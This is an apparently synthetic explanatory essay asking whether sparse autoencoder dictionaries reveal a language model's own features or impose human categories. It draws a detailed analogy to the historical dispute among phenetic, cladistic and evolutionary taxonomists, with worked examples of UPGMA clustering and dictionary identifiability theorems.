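# Do sparse feature dictionaries reveal a network's own categories or impose ours?

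## What a sparse dictionary is and which choices shape it

A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions used to break a neural network's internal activity into parts small enough to name. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers usually make one by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds the first network's activity from a few entries in the list at a time. Many of the entries match something people already have a word for.

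*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows two entries, learned from the small open language model Pythia-410m, that appear to be active on text about food service. One passage concerns purveyors of food, and another concerns a food establishment that needs a certified manager. Pythia may have a category for food service that its later layers use to predict the next word. Or the procedure may have created that category from activity the network organises in some other way, and a reader recognised it because they already had the concept. Biologists argued for decades over a similar question, whether clustering organisms by similarity finds real lineages.

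### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, for each token. This list is called the activation, and it can be pictured as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

Looking for a network's categories in single neurons, each of which is one number, mostly fails because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look at directions, which are fixed mixtures of many neurons. They expect directions to carry meaning because of the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) breaks this hypothesis into two claims: concepts combine by adding their vectors, and the length of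 a concept's vector is its strength. The activation for "cheap sushi" would then be roughly a food vector plus a price vector, plus a good deal else.

The hypothesis has a weak version, that some concepts work this way, and a strong version, that all of them do. Sharkey and colleagues cite two kinds of support for the weak version, the success of simple linear classifiers and of steering, which means adding a direction to the activation to shift the output. They also cite counterexamples to the strong version in some models. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* addresses a more demanding claim, that a feature is a direction with a specific function in the model and that any mechanism can be usefully broken down into such directions.

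Then there is the matter of room. A space of four thousand dimensions has only four thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs more concepts than that. But it has vastly more directions that are *almost* at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them such overlapping directions. In symbols, an activation x with n numbers is a sum

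x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the a's are zero. The zeros matter. Reading off one direction picks up a little of every other direction that is active, and the signal survives only if few of them are active at once.

### The autoencoder, step by step

If that picture is right, recovering the directions and their amounts from observed activations is a standard problem called dictionary learning, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out. Older tools such as principal component analysis cannot solve it because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, while an SAE can return more.

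Its encoder has a set of weights and an offset for every unit. It multiplies the activation by the weights, adds the offset, and replaces any negative result with zero (an operation called a ReLU). Out comes the sparse code z, a much longer list than the activation and almost entirely zeros. The decoder holds one direction d for each unit, scales it by that unit's value in the code, and adds up the results:

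z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, W and b are the encoder's weights and offsets, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The squared error term favors accurate reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total magnitude of the code values, and λ sets its weight. Without a further constraint, an SAE could reduce the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged by halving every code value and doubling the length of every direction. To prevent this, implementers either fix the directions at length one or include the length in the penalty. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest code values for each token. Either way, the method has a sparsity prior, a built-in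 preference for explanations that use few active units.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes dictionaries for the language model Qwen3-8B, whose activations each have 4,096 numbers. Each dictionary has 65,536 units, 16 times as many, and the encoder keeps 50 or 100 of these units per token.

A dictionary feature is a learned unit, which consists of a direction and a rule for when it is active. Some researchers call this unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for a concept the model operates on, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* does. Others call the learned units "features" from the start, and so build into their wording the hypothesis that the units are such concepts. The loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, with no term for meaning or for what later layers do with the activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov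 and colleagues (2026) stress that recovering some underlying structure is a separate outcome that needs its own test.

### One vector, several decompositions

Take an activation with two numbers, x = (3, 4), and a dictionary of three directions, each of length one: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). All of these sums rebuild x exactly:

- 3d₁ + 4d₂
- 1.5d₁ + 2d₂ + 2.5d₃
- 5d₃

For any t between 0 and 5, the sum (3 − 0.6t)d₁ + (4 − 0.8t)d₂ + t·d₃ also has zero reconstruction error, so there are infinitely many solutions that reconstruction error can't distinguish. The L1 penalty does distinguish them, because the code values add up to 7 − 0.4t. This total is smallest at t = 5, where only d₃ is active. The number of active units is also smallest there.

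Whether this result is correct depends on how later layers use the directions. Suppose d₁ stands for food and d₂ for price, that later layers read the two separately, and that food and price happen to occur together in the training text in about this proportion. The SAE then produces one unit, which a reader would label "restaurant prices" but which the network never uses as a unit. If later layers respond to d₃ itself, the same result is correct, even though the arithmetic is identical in both cases.

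The form of the sparsity rule also affects which features are identified in an activation, even when the vector and dictionary stay the same. For x = (3, 1), both 3d₁ + d₂ and 2.25d₁ + 1.25d₃ reconstruct x exactly using two units, so a limit of two active units allows either. An L1 penalty favors the second because its code values sum to 3.5 rather than 4. With a limit of one unit, the best approximation is 3d₁, and the rest of x is left as reconstruction error.

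The L1 penalty also has the side effect of shrinking the coefficient, even when the right unit is chosen. For example, with x = (3, 4) and λ = 1, the loss is smallest at 4.5d₃, not 5d₃. Much of the later work on encoders tried to remove this bias. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that removing it does not settle whether the directions are right.

### What the analyst chooses

Real dictionaries learn their directions as well as their codes, which leaves much more open than in the toy case. The analyst decides much of this before training begins.

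The first choice is dictionary size, which affects which concepts get their own units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found what looks like a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to contain a unit for it. Larger dictionaries can also divide a concept more finely, which is called feature splitting. Where a small dictionary has a unit for cats, a larger one may have units for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine coons. In a related effect, absorption, a specific unit activates in place of a general one in some cases. For example, a unit for words that begin with "e" does not activate on "elephant", because the elephant unit already carries that information. Sharkey and colleagues observe that, in the limit, a dictionary could assign one unit to every data point and reconstruct all the data without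 explaining any of it.

L0, the average number of dictionary features active on one input, can matter just as much. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who built artificial activations from 128 known directions. An SAE limited to 20 active units recovered 98.4% of the directions, but only 23.4% when the limit was 50. Nobody knows the correct number for a real network, and a bad choice may have little effect on reconstruction quality. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared L0 targets of 80 and 160 on a small Qwen model. Reconstruction accuracy barely differed, although the higher target generally preserved more of the model's performance.

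Next comes the encoder, where each design carries its own assumption about how concepts lie in the space. The main types are these:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the original design described above.
- JumpReLU gives each unit a learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so the amounts do not shrink.
- TopK keeps exactly k units for every token, whether the token is a comma or a dense technical term.
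- BatchTopK spreads the same budget over a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more units than others.
- Matryoshka training nests dictionaries inside one another. The first stretch of units must rebuild the activation alone, then a longer stretch must, and so on.

The type of encoder alone can decide whether an SAE recovers the directions that generated its data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, each direction equally likely to be active, and gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. They counted a direction as found when its cosine similarity to a learned one exceeded 0.8 (1 means identical, 0 a right angle). TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. The test is artificial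 and doesn't show which encoder suits a language model.

The training text also affects which categories a dictionary contains. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues on refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good units for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. So a category's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

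The analyst then chooses which part of the network to examine. Each layer usually gets its own dictionary, so a category that the network spreads over several layers may show up as several units, or not clearly at all. Within a layer, the analyst can choose from several sites: the output of the attention step (which moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP (the block of neurons that follows it), and the residual stream (the running total that both add to). Templeton et al. chose the residual stream at the middle layer partly because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there. He et al. found that reconstructions of attention outputs preserved the model's performance less well than reconstructions at the other two sites.

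Even with all of this fixed, training starts from random numbers, so a different random seed can produce a different list. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes extra seeds for some of its dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, which lets outsiders compare runs that differ only in the seed.

The last choice is how to name the units. People have mostly used language models for this, and the field also uses the procedure as one of its standard scores.

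### How researchers score a dictionary

Explained variance measures reconstruction. It is the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary's reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, the three encoders that found almost none of the true directions still scored about 0.67, which many readers would take for a respectable dictionary. Nor does the score track what the missing part was doing. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million units for OpenAI's GPT-4: with its reconstructions in place of the real activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

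The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model's written description of a dictionary feature predicts when that feature is active. For each feature, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini to describe what the passages had in common. They then assembled 100 test passages, 50 that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini saw only the description and guessed which passages activated the feature. The score is the share of correct guesses, so chance is 0.5.

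A loose description can score very well on this test. For example, a unit might be active only on restaurant hygiene rules but have the description "food". If two of the 50 random passages mention food, the guesser gets only those two wrong, and the description scores 0.98. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a description as well supported only when it also passes a test with hard negatives, which here would be passages about food that don't activate the unit.

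### Three things a unit might reflect

Suppose the food-service unit passes a careful version of this test. There are still three quite different situations it could have come from.

The direction might be a model variable, a quantity that the network's later computation uses. If so, later layers would, for example, raise the probability of "menu" or "kitchen" as activity along that direction increases.

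A feature might instead reflect a regularity in the data that shows up in the activations but that the network doesn't use. Texts about food service share words, topics and sources, so their activations will resemble one another even if no later layer treats the resemblance as a unit. The essay *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, written at the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which help explain their statistical structure, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. It warns that any method that studies each layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations. In one partial remedy, McDougall and colleagues gave a few of their dictionaries a short extra round of training that also rewards reconstructions for preserving the network's predictions.

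The unit might instead be a product of the method, like "restaurant prices" in the worked example. Training keeps such a direction because it reduces the number of active units, and a different L0, encoder or seed might replace it with something else.

A unit can reflect the model's own variables, regularities in the text, the sparsity rule, or a mix of these. A network trained on text is likely to learn regularities in the text and use them, and a sparsity rule can merge two model variables into one tidy unit. The automated interpretability score cannot distinguish these sources, because it compares a description with the unit's activity on text, and a unit from any of them can have activity that is easy to describe.

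### From one layer to millions of units

Before SAEs were used on language models, early versions learned directly from images and found units for edges, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position*. The current wave of work took off in October 2023, when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of readable units from a one-layer language model. It was not yet clear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic showed that it did, using Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Their best-known unit was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had learned from text alone. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, however, 65% of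 the units were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and only about 12 million units were active.

More recent releases mostly have smaller dictionaries and far more of them.

| Release | Networks | Units per dictionary | Active units per token | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 | ReLU |
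| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes, every layer | 16,000 to 1 million (the largest at four layers only) | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU |
| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | TopK |
| He and colleagues | three Qwen3 chat models | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 | JumpReLU |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses one of the smaller dictionary sizes, about 16,000 units per layer, but across the 26 layers of a Gemma model that makes 425,984 units. In *Qwen-Scope*, the 27-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with about 82,000 units each, or about 5.2 million for a single setting of k. Nobody can read that many entries by hand, so language models write most of the labels.

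## How biologists argued over similarity and descent

Biologists met a similar problem in the late 1950s, when a few of them began to group organisms by calculation. Until then, systematics, the branch of biology that classifies organisms and studies their relationships, had depended on specialists who might spend a career on one family of beetles. The new methods needed only a table of measurements and worked on any kind of organism. The resulting groups often looked sensible, but three schools of biologists argued into the 1980s about whether that made them real.

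### The case for expert judgment

The zoologists Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson led the established school of evolutionary taxonomy. They wanted a classification to reflect both branching (which lineages split from which) and divergence (how much each lineage changed afterwards). For example, birds and crocodiles are more closely related to each other than either is to lizards, but birds have changed so much that the traditional system puts them in their own class and leaves crocodiles with lizards among the reptiles. A classification based only on branching would not show that change.

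Evolutionary taxonomists also gave more weight to some characters (traits on which organisms can differ, such as the number of vertebrae) than to others. Unequal weights are easy to defend because of convergence, in which unrelated lineages evolve the same trait, often because they live in similar ways. A streamlined body, for example, is poor evidence that a dolphin is a kind of fish. Someone who knows the animals well has a fair idea which traits are misleading.

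Outsiders couldn't check the taxonomist's judgment. Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, recounts how Simpson listed eight steps in a taxonomist's work, from selecting specimens to naming groups, and added that the real sequence involves "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking". Sterner observes that almost all of the expert's practical knowledge was in the backtracking. Two specialists on the same insects could follow different procedures, and a reader had little basis for choosing between them. Inger (1973), in *Numerical Taxonomy*, had serious doubts about the numerical methods but conceded that traditional taxonomists almost never spelled out their own.

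### The case for similarity

Between June 1957 and July 1958, three groups independently published much the same alternative. Sterner traces it to outsiders who wanted to use classifications without having to take a specialist's word for them. Peter Sneath, who had trained in medicine, had sorted 38 strains of bacteria into two broad groups and wanted to know whether the groups were two species. He found that bacterial taxonomists stressed some characters over others for no reason he could see. Geoffrey Harrison, who worked with Arthur Cain at Oxford, had the same difficulty with ancient human skulls.

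Robert Sokal was well trained in statistics and had little interest in taxonomy. Over lunch, he bet his colleagues at the University of Kansas that he could classify organisms better with mathematics than they could by traditional means. One of them, the bee specialist Charles Michener, gave him data on 122 characters of 98 species. The calculated groups were slightly better than Michener's own, and Michener embraced them. The two men took a couple of years to realize that the calculation had made no use of evolution.

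The phenetic school classified organisms by overall similarity across many characters. In *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963), Sokal and Sneath accepted any character that was not logically redundant and gave every character equal weight. They also ordered the work so that each step used only the output of the step before, and they allowed inferences about ancestry only after the classification was complete.

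The pheneticists' best argument was that using ancestry to classify organisms could be circular. Suppose a taxonomist uses a guess about ancestry to decide which characters matter, groups the organisms by those characters, and then infers their ancestry from the groups. The groups will seem to support the guess, but only because the taxonomist used it to make them. Fossils could sometimes provide independent evidence, but many groups have hardly any. A classification that leaves ancestry out can serve as separate evidence about it. It is also repeatable, since two people who start from the same table of characters and follow the same rules will get the same groups.

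The pheneticists also explained why their groups should not depend only on which traits someone happened to measure. They treated the measured traits as a statistical sample from a much larger population, ultimately contained in the genome, so they expected the classification to stabilize as the sample grew. They also had their own idea of a natural group. According to *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees* (Kranke, 2024), Sneath wanted the classification that held the most information and predicted the most. If a gull belongs to a good phenetic group, its membership should help predict traits that nobody has measured yet.

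### How clustering can join the wrong pair

One of the standard phenetic methods was UPGMA, short for "unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean". Gary Schnell used it in 1970 to group gulls and their relatives by 51 skeletal measurements. It works like this:

1. Calculate a distance between every two organisms.
2. Join the two with the smallest distance into a group.
3. Set the distance from the new group to each remaining organism at the average of its members' distances.
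4. Repeat, joining organisms or groups, until everything is in one tree.

The result is a tree diagram called a phenogram, in which the height of each join shows how different the joined groups are.

Now take three lineages, A, B and C, where A and B are sisters (each other's closest relatives), and ten characters that have each changed exactly once. One character changed on the stem that A and B share. After A and B split, six more changed in A and one changed in B. The last two changed in C. The distance between two lineages is the number of characters on which they differ, which here equals the length of the path between them on the true tree:

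AB = 6 + 1 = 7

AC = 6 + 1 + 2 = 9

BC = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4

UPGMA joins B with C first, because 4 is the smallest distance, and then adds A at an average distance of (7 + 9)/2 = 8. So the tree pairs B with C even though B's closest relative is A. The measurements are correct, but B and C resemble each other because neither has changed much, while A has changed a lot. A corresponds roughly to the bird, B to the crocodile and C to the lizard.

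The error comes entirely from unequal rates. B and C are both 2 units from the common ancestor of all three. If A had changed at the same rate as they did, its own branch would be 1 unit long, the distance AB would be 2, and UPGMA would correctly join A with B. It would also do so if A's branch were any other length under 3 units, because AB would still be less than BC, which is 4.

Measuring more characters doesn't help. With a thousand characters that changed in the same proportions, the distances are 700, 900 and 400, and UPGMA joins B with C again. The pheneticists were right that a classification can become stable as characters accumulate, but a stable classification can still join the wrong pair.

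### Hennig's criterion

The third school, cladistics, goes back to the German entomologist Willi Hennig. In *Phylogenetic Systematics* (1966), the English version of his book, he argued that the system of descent should be biology's general reference system. Cladists accept only monophyletic groups, each made up of an ancestral species and all its descendants. Reptiles without birds are not monophyletic, because the last common ancestor of crocodiles and lizards is also an ancestor of birds.

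Hennig identified such groups by counting only shared derived characters, meaning states that arose as novelties within the lineage. Kranke gives an example from a 1985 study of fairy shrimps. Two of the species have a rounded appendage at the front of the head, and the other seven have a two-lobed one. The common ancestor of all nine had the two-lobed form, and the rounded form arose later. The rounded appendage is therefore evidence that the two species belong together, but the two-lobed one isn't evidence that the other seven do, because any of the nine could have kept it.

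The same rule corrects the UPGMA example:

| Pair | Character states in common | Derived states in common |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 6 | 0 |

All six states that B and C share are ancestral states that A lost. Only the change on the stem shared by A and B is evidence of which two are sisters, and it correctly groups A with B. UPGMA also used that change, but weighted it the same as everything else.

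Inger shows the effect in real frogs, using six characters. The painted frogs (Discoglossidae) share four of the six states with the tailed frogs (Ascaphidae) and four with the clawed frogs and their relatives (Pipidae), so they are equally similar to both groups overall. When Inger counted only derived states, the painted frogs shared none with the tailed frogs and two with the clawed frogs: a spine with fewer than nine vertebrae in front of the pelvis, and the loss of the tail muscles. In a larger comparison of twelve frog families, removing the primitive states changed several relationships in the tree.

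Cladists still had to use judgment to decide which state of a character came first, and Inger points out that this takes biological understanding. Pheneticists could fairly object that this brought back guesses about history. Hennig accepted that his reasoning was circular when written out as a deduction, but denied that this made it bad research. A biologist could check a proposed relationship against geography, physiology or another set of characters, correct it, and check again.

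Real characters, unlike the ten in the example, also conflict, because some change more than once. Cladists resolved these conflicts by parsimony, preferring the tree that needed the fewest changes in total. Sokal and Joseph Camin had published a computer method based on this principle in 1965, so the schools never divided neatly by the tools they used.

Inger criticized how Camin and Sokal's version searched for trees. The program moved one organism at a time and kept a new tree only if it needed fewer changes, so it could stop at a tree that no single move improved, even if a better one existed. Where it stopped depended on the order of the data cards, much as the features an SAE learns can depend on its random seed. Inger also objected to parsimony itself, because a tree with one more change than the minimum may be the true one if the repeated changes it requires evolve easily. Joseph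 Felsenstein later proved that parsimony, too, can converge on a wrong tree as data accumulate.

### Characters, coefficients and clustering rules

The pheneticists' main promise was repeatability, and they kept it in the sense that the same data and rules gave the same groups. But the analyst still had to choose the data and the rules.

The result depends first on which characters a biologist measures. If the biologist in the worked example had not measured four of the six characters that changed in A, the distances would have been AB 3, AC 5 and BC 4, and UPGMA would have joined A with B. Equal weighting doesn't prevent this, because a character left out of the table has a weight of zero. Two closely linked measurements can also give one underlying change double weight.

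The choice of similarity coefficient can also change which organisms are grouped together. Suppose we compare organisms on ten traits that each either has or lacks. P has only trait 1, Q has only trait 2, and R has traits 1, 3, 4 and 5. The simple matching coefficient counts agreement on any trait, including traits that both organisms lack. It gives P and Q a similarity of 0.8 and P and R only 0.7, so P is grouped with Q. The Jaccard coefficient ignores traits that both lack. It gives P and Q a similarity of zero and P and R 0.25, so P is grouped with R. Using either coefficient therefore assumes an answer to the biological question of whether two organisms resemble each other because neither has wings.

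The clustering rule can also change the groups. In Inger's frog data, one family had similarities of 0.33 and 0.42 to two others that had already been grouped together. Its similarity to the pair is 0.42 if the analyst uses the closer member (single linkage), 0.375 with the average, and 0.33 with the more distant member (complete linkage). If the same family had a similarity of 0.40 to a fourth family, single linkage would put it with the pair, while the other two rules would put it with the fourth family.

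There were many such options, and Inger compared the new methods to mushrooms after warm rain, but taxonomists had no good way to choose between them. Inger noted that numerical taxonomists could often test their conclusions only by checking whether they agreed with a traditional classification. Sokal's bee study had this weakness, since the main evidence of its success was that an expert on bees liked the result. That is some evidence, because a method that scattered obvious relatives across the tree would have failed this test. But it can't show that the calculation found groups independently of the expert's ideas about what a group looks like.

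### How the dispute ended

In 1983, Sokal still wrote of a "continuing contest" in *The Phenetics-Cladistics Controversy*. David Hull describes the cladists as the winners in *Science as a Process* (1988), the most familiar history of the period. Andrew Brower and Randall Schuh likewise describe a consensus that the cladistic approach has compelling advantages in their 2021 textbook.

Kranke disagrees, having studied how biologists used their diagrams more than the doctrines they defended. In Kranke's account, molecular phylogenetics, the field that now builds most evolutionary trees, began outside systematics. Margaret Dayhoff, a physical chemist, and Richard Eck, a mathematician, published the first computer-generated tree from protein data in 1966, and Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash published another in 1967. None of the early molecular researchers had trained in taxonomy, and most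 did not know about the taxonomists' dispute. When molecular data came to dominate in the 1980s, systematists adopted the molecular researchers' methods and brought tools from both sides of that dispute.

UPGMA was one of those tools. Textbooks on molecular phylogenetics still present it as a way to build evolutionary trees, provided that the rate of change is roughly constant across lineages. The same algorithm produced phenograms, which the pheneticists had said were not claims about descent. Biologists came to read its output as such a claim and added the condition that makes this reading reasonable. Kranke also quotes a textbook in which Lindell Bromham warns against forgetting the condition, because a tree drawn from distances shows similarities and differences and may or may not match the evolutionary history.

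Parsimony also survived, though many molecular researchers now prefer methods that use an explicit statistical model of how sequences change. Some cladists have kept parsimony on principle. In *Systematics and Parsimony*, Brower recalls that in 2016 the editors of *Cladistics* declared parsimony the journal's "epistemological paradigm".

The pheneticists' way of working may have lasted better than their idea of a natural group. Sterner credits them with dividing systematics into two kinds of job. Specialists on particular organisms fill in a table of characters and interpret the finished tree, while methodologists study the calculations in between, often with no knowledge of the organisms. The evolutionary taxonomists' view that classification should reflect evolution also lasted, but their informal weighing of characters lost ground as computers took over more of the work.

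Kranke makes a good case that no school's methods won outright, but Hull's version is more accurate about what counts as a group. Biologists who run UPGMA today, on sequences instead of skeletal measurements, are usually trying to recover descent, and they count it as a failure if the method joins B with C. They are using the cladists' standard for a group, whichever program they run.

### Defining a real group

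Joining B with C is an error only if the aim is to recover descent. It correctly summarizes overall similarity, since B and C differ least. A pheneticist could therefore find no failure in the worked example, and more data on A, B and C would not have changed anyone's mind. Sneath and Sokal themselves wrote in 1973, in a passage Kranke quotes, that phenetic and cladistic analysis often used the same coefficients and algorithms. The important difference was in the assumptions behind them and the conclusions people drew.

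So the schools could not test one another's methods until they agreed on what those methods should find. Sterner and Lidgard (2014) describe the mathematical turn in taxonomy as a normative activity, in which people argued for a methodology along with its own criteria of good research. On that reading, much of the dispute was about what should count as success, and no experiment settled it. Descent became the usual target as biologists grew more interested in evolutionary history than in classification for its own sake.

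With descent as the target, biologists could answer questions about their methods. They could work out how unequal rates of evolution must be before UPGMA fails, try methods on organisms whose ancestry they had recorded, or compare a result with what the same method produced from shuffled data.

### From organisms to activations

The comparison with sparse dictionaries goes as follows:

| Systematics | Sparse dictionaries |
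|---|---|
| organism | activation |
| character | coordinate (one number in the activation) |
| cluster | dictionary feature |
| lineage | model variable |

SAE training has something close to equal weighting built in, because the squared error counts a miss of a given size the same in every coordinate, however later layers use that coordinate. A large variation that doesn't affect the network's output can therefore shape the dictionary more than a small one that does, just as the six changes in A outweighed the single change on the stem. Like the group made up of B and C, the "restaurant prices" unit summarizes the data efficiently and is a mistake only if someone takes it to be a model variable.

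The comparison is inexact in places. A cluster contains whole organisms, each with one place in the tree, but an activation is a sum of many dictionary features. A single coordinate, unlike a character, often has no clear meaning. Nothing in an activation marks some similarities as derived and others as primitive, so Hennig's criterion has no direct translation. The nearest equivalent would be a rule that counts only the differences that later layers respond to.

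People who study networks have one important advantage over biologists who study descent. Biologists have to infer ancient lineages from the traces they left, because nobody can go back and change a species to see what would have descended from it. A network researcher can change an activation along one direction, run the rest of the network and look at the output. They can also repeat the same input with a different change, or retrain the whole network from a new random start. If "restaurant prices" is only a summary, such experiments might reveal that.

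The second difference favors the biologists, who could be confident that there were lineages to find even while they disagreed about how to find them, because life has one branching history. Bacteria that swap genes complicate the branching, but the swaps are part of that history too. A network may have no counterpart to this history. Its later layers certainly respond to something in the activation, but there might be several equally good ways to divide that something into variables, or no tidy way. In that case, even a precise definition of "model variable" might not pick out a single correct dictionary.

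## The view that dictionaries recover the network's own units

Some researchers think a network could have one correct set of units, a view philosophers would call realism. They argue mathematically that if a network builds each activation by adding up a few parts from a long list, a method that looks for a few parts, such as a sparse dictionary, can find the ones the network used. The sparsity prior would then be a true assumption about networks. Similarly, the tree-building method UPGMA recovers descent if all lineages change at about the same rate.

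### The argument from sparsity

Bricken and colleagues start from the old idea that most of the things worth tracking are absent at any given moment. Very little text involves both Korean and HTTP requests, for example, so overlapping directions for the two would rarely interfere. This sparsity also lets a researcher undo the overlap. The activations of the 512 neurons in Bricken and colleagues' small model normally can't determine the strengths of 4,096 features, but they may if nearly all of those strengths are zero.

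Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. But they thought that finding similar features in different models suggested that features exist beyond any one model.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make a bolder argument in three steps. They assume that a set of hidden variables generates the data, such as whether an image contains an elephant. Reizinger and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to perfection on a classification task has activations that are a linear function of those variables. Klindt and colleagues then use sparse coding to separate the variables and interpretability scores to check the result. To illustrate, they added a vision model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball,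 and the sum was close to the model's activations for a picture of both.

Reizinger and colleagues' theorem assumes as many variables as dimensions, so it doesn't directly cover superposition, where there are more variables than dimensions, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The final check also assumes that the true variables are easier for people to interpret than mixtures of them, which is part of the dispute.

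### When only one dictionary fits

In the earlier example, the activation (3, 4) had infinitely many exact decompositions, but a large collection of activations need not have as many. Mathematicians worked out why years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

Their central requirement, the spark condition, is that no two different codes with at most k active units produce the same activation. The toy dictionary of three directions in a plane meets this condition for k = 1, so 5d₃ is the only one-unit description of (3, 4). The dictionary does not meet it for k = 2. Real activations have many more dimensions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every dictionary meets the condition if the space has at least 2k dimensions, which is 100 for 50 active units.

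The directions also have to be learned from data. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which the data determine them. When these hold, any algorithm that reconstructs the data within the sparsity limit recovers the original directions and codes, apart from their order and scale.

Garfinkle and Hillar extended this result to noisy data and to dictionaries that are somewhat too large. For m directions with k active at a time, their guarantee needs this many samples:

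N = m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from m. With 64 directions and 8 active, N is about 2 trillion. With 65,536 directions and 50 active, as in one of the Qwen dictionaries, N has more than 180 digits. An SAE may succeed with far less data, since this number is sufficient and may not be necessary, but the theorem doesn't promise that it will.

### The atomic theory

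Most of these results fix the size of the dictionary and the number of active units in advance, and nobody knows either number for a language model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow both to vary. They begin with a postulate:

f(x) = Az(x)

Here x is a text and f(x) is the vector that represents it. A holds M directions of length one, and z(x) lists the amount of each, with no negative amounts and at most K above zero. Peng and colleagues call these features atoms. Their theorems also need A and z to meet two conditions.

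The condition on A is the lower restricted isometry property. It requires that, for some fixed γ > 0, ‖Av‖ is at least γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two codes with K active atoms differ in at most 2K places, so clearly different codes always produce clearly different activations. The spark condition guarantees only that different codes don't produce identical activations.

The condition on z, called richness, is that every set of K atoms must occur together in some texts, in amounts so varied that no finite number of fixed relationships between the amounts covers every case. The "restaurant prices" unit was possible because food and price kept occurring in the same proportion, which richness rules out. Richness is an idealization that no real model strictly meets, because a model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many texts.

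Theorem 1 compares the atoms with any alternative dictionary that also reproduces every activation exactly and has the isometry property. No alternative can work with fewer than K units per text. An alternative with the same M and K must be the same dictionary in a different order. One with fewer than M units must use at least 2K units on some text. For example, if a network had 100,000 atoms with at most 50 active per text, a dictionary of 99,999 units would need at least 100 on some text. The theorem does not rule out a different dictionary that is larger and also uses more units per text.

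The proof starts with any K atoms and the space of activations they can produce. A rival has only finitely many sets of units, so by richness, one of these sets must cover the whole space, which takes at least K units. The proof then isolates a single atom, such as "tree", by choosing two sets of K atoms that share only "tree". If the rival has the same M and K, it has two matching sets, and the one unit they share must point in the direction of "tree". Peng and colleagues show that a smaller rival must sometimes need 2K units, because otherwise each atom could be paired with a different rival unit and the rival couldn't be smaller.

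### Why not invent "sidewalktree"?

Peng and colleagues explain the result with a vocabulary game. Someone looks out of the same window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. Replacing "tree" and "sidewalk" with one invented word, "sidewalktree", shortens both the dictionary and every description. But to describe a tree on its own, the speaker has to invent a second word and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary is then as large as it was with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a tree takes two words instead of one.

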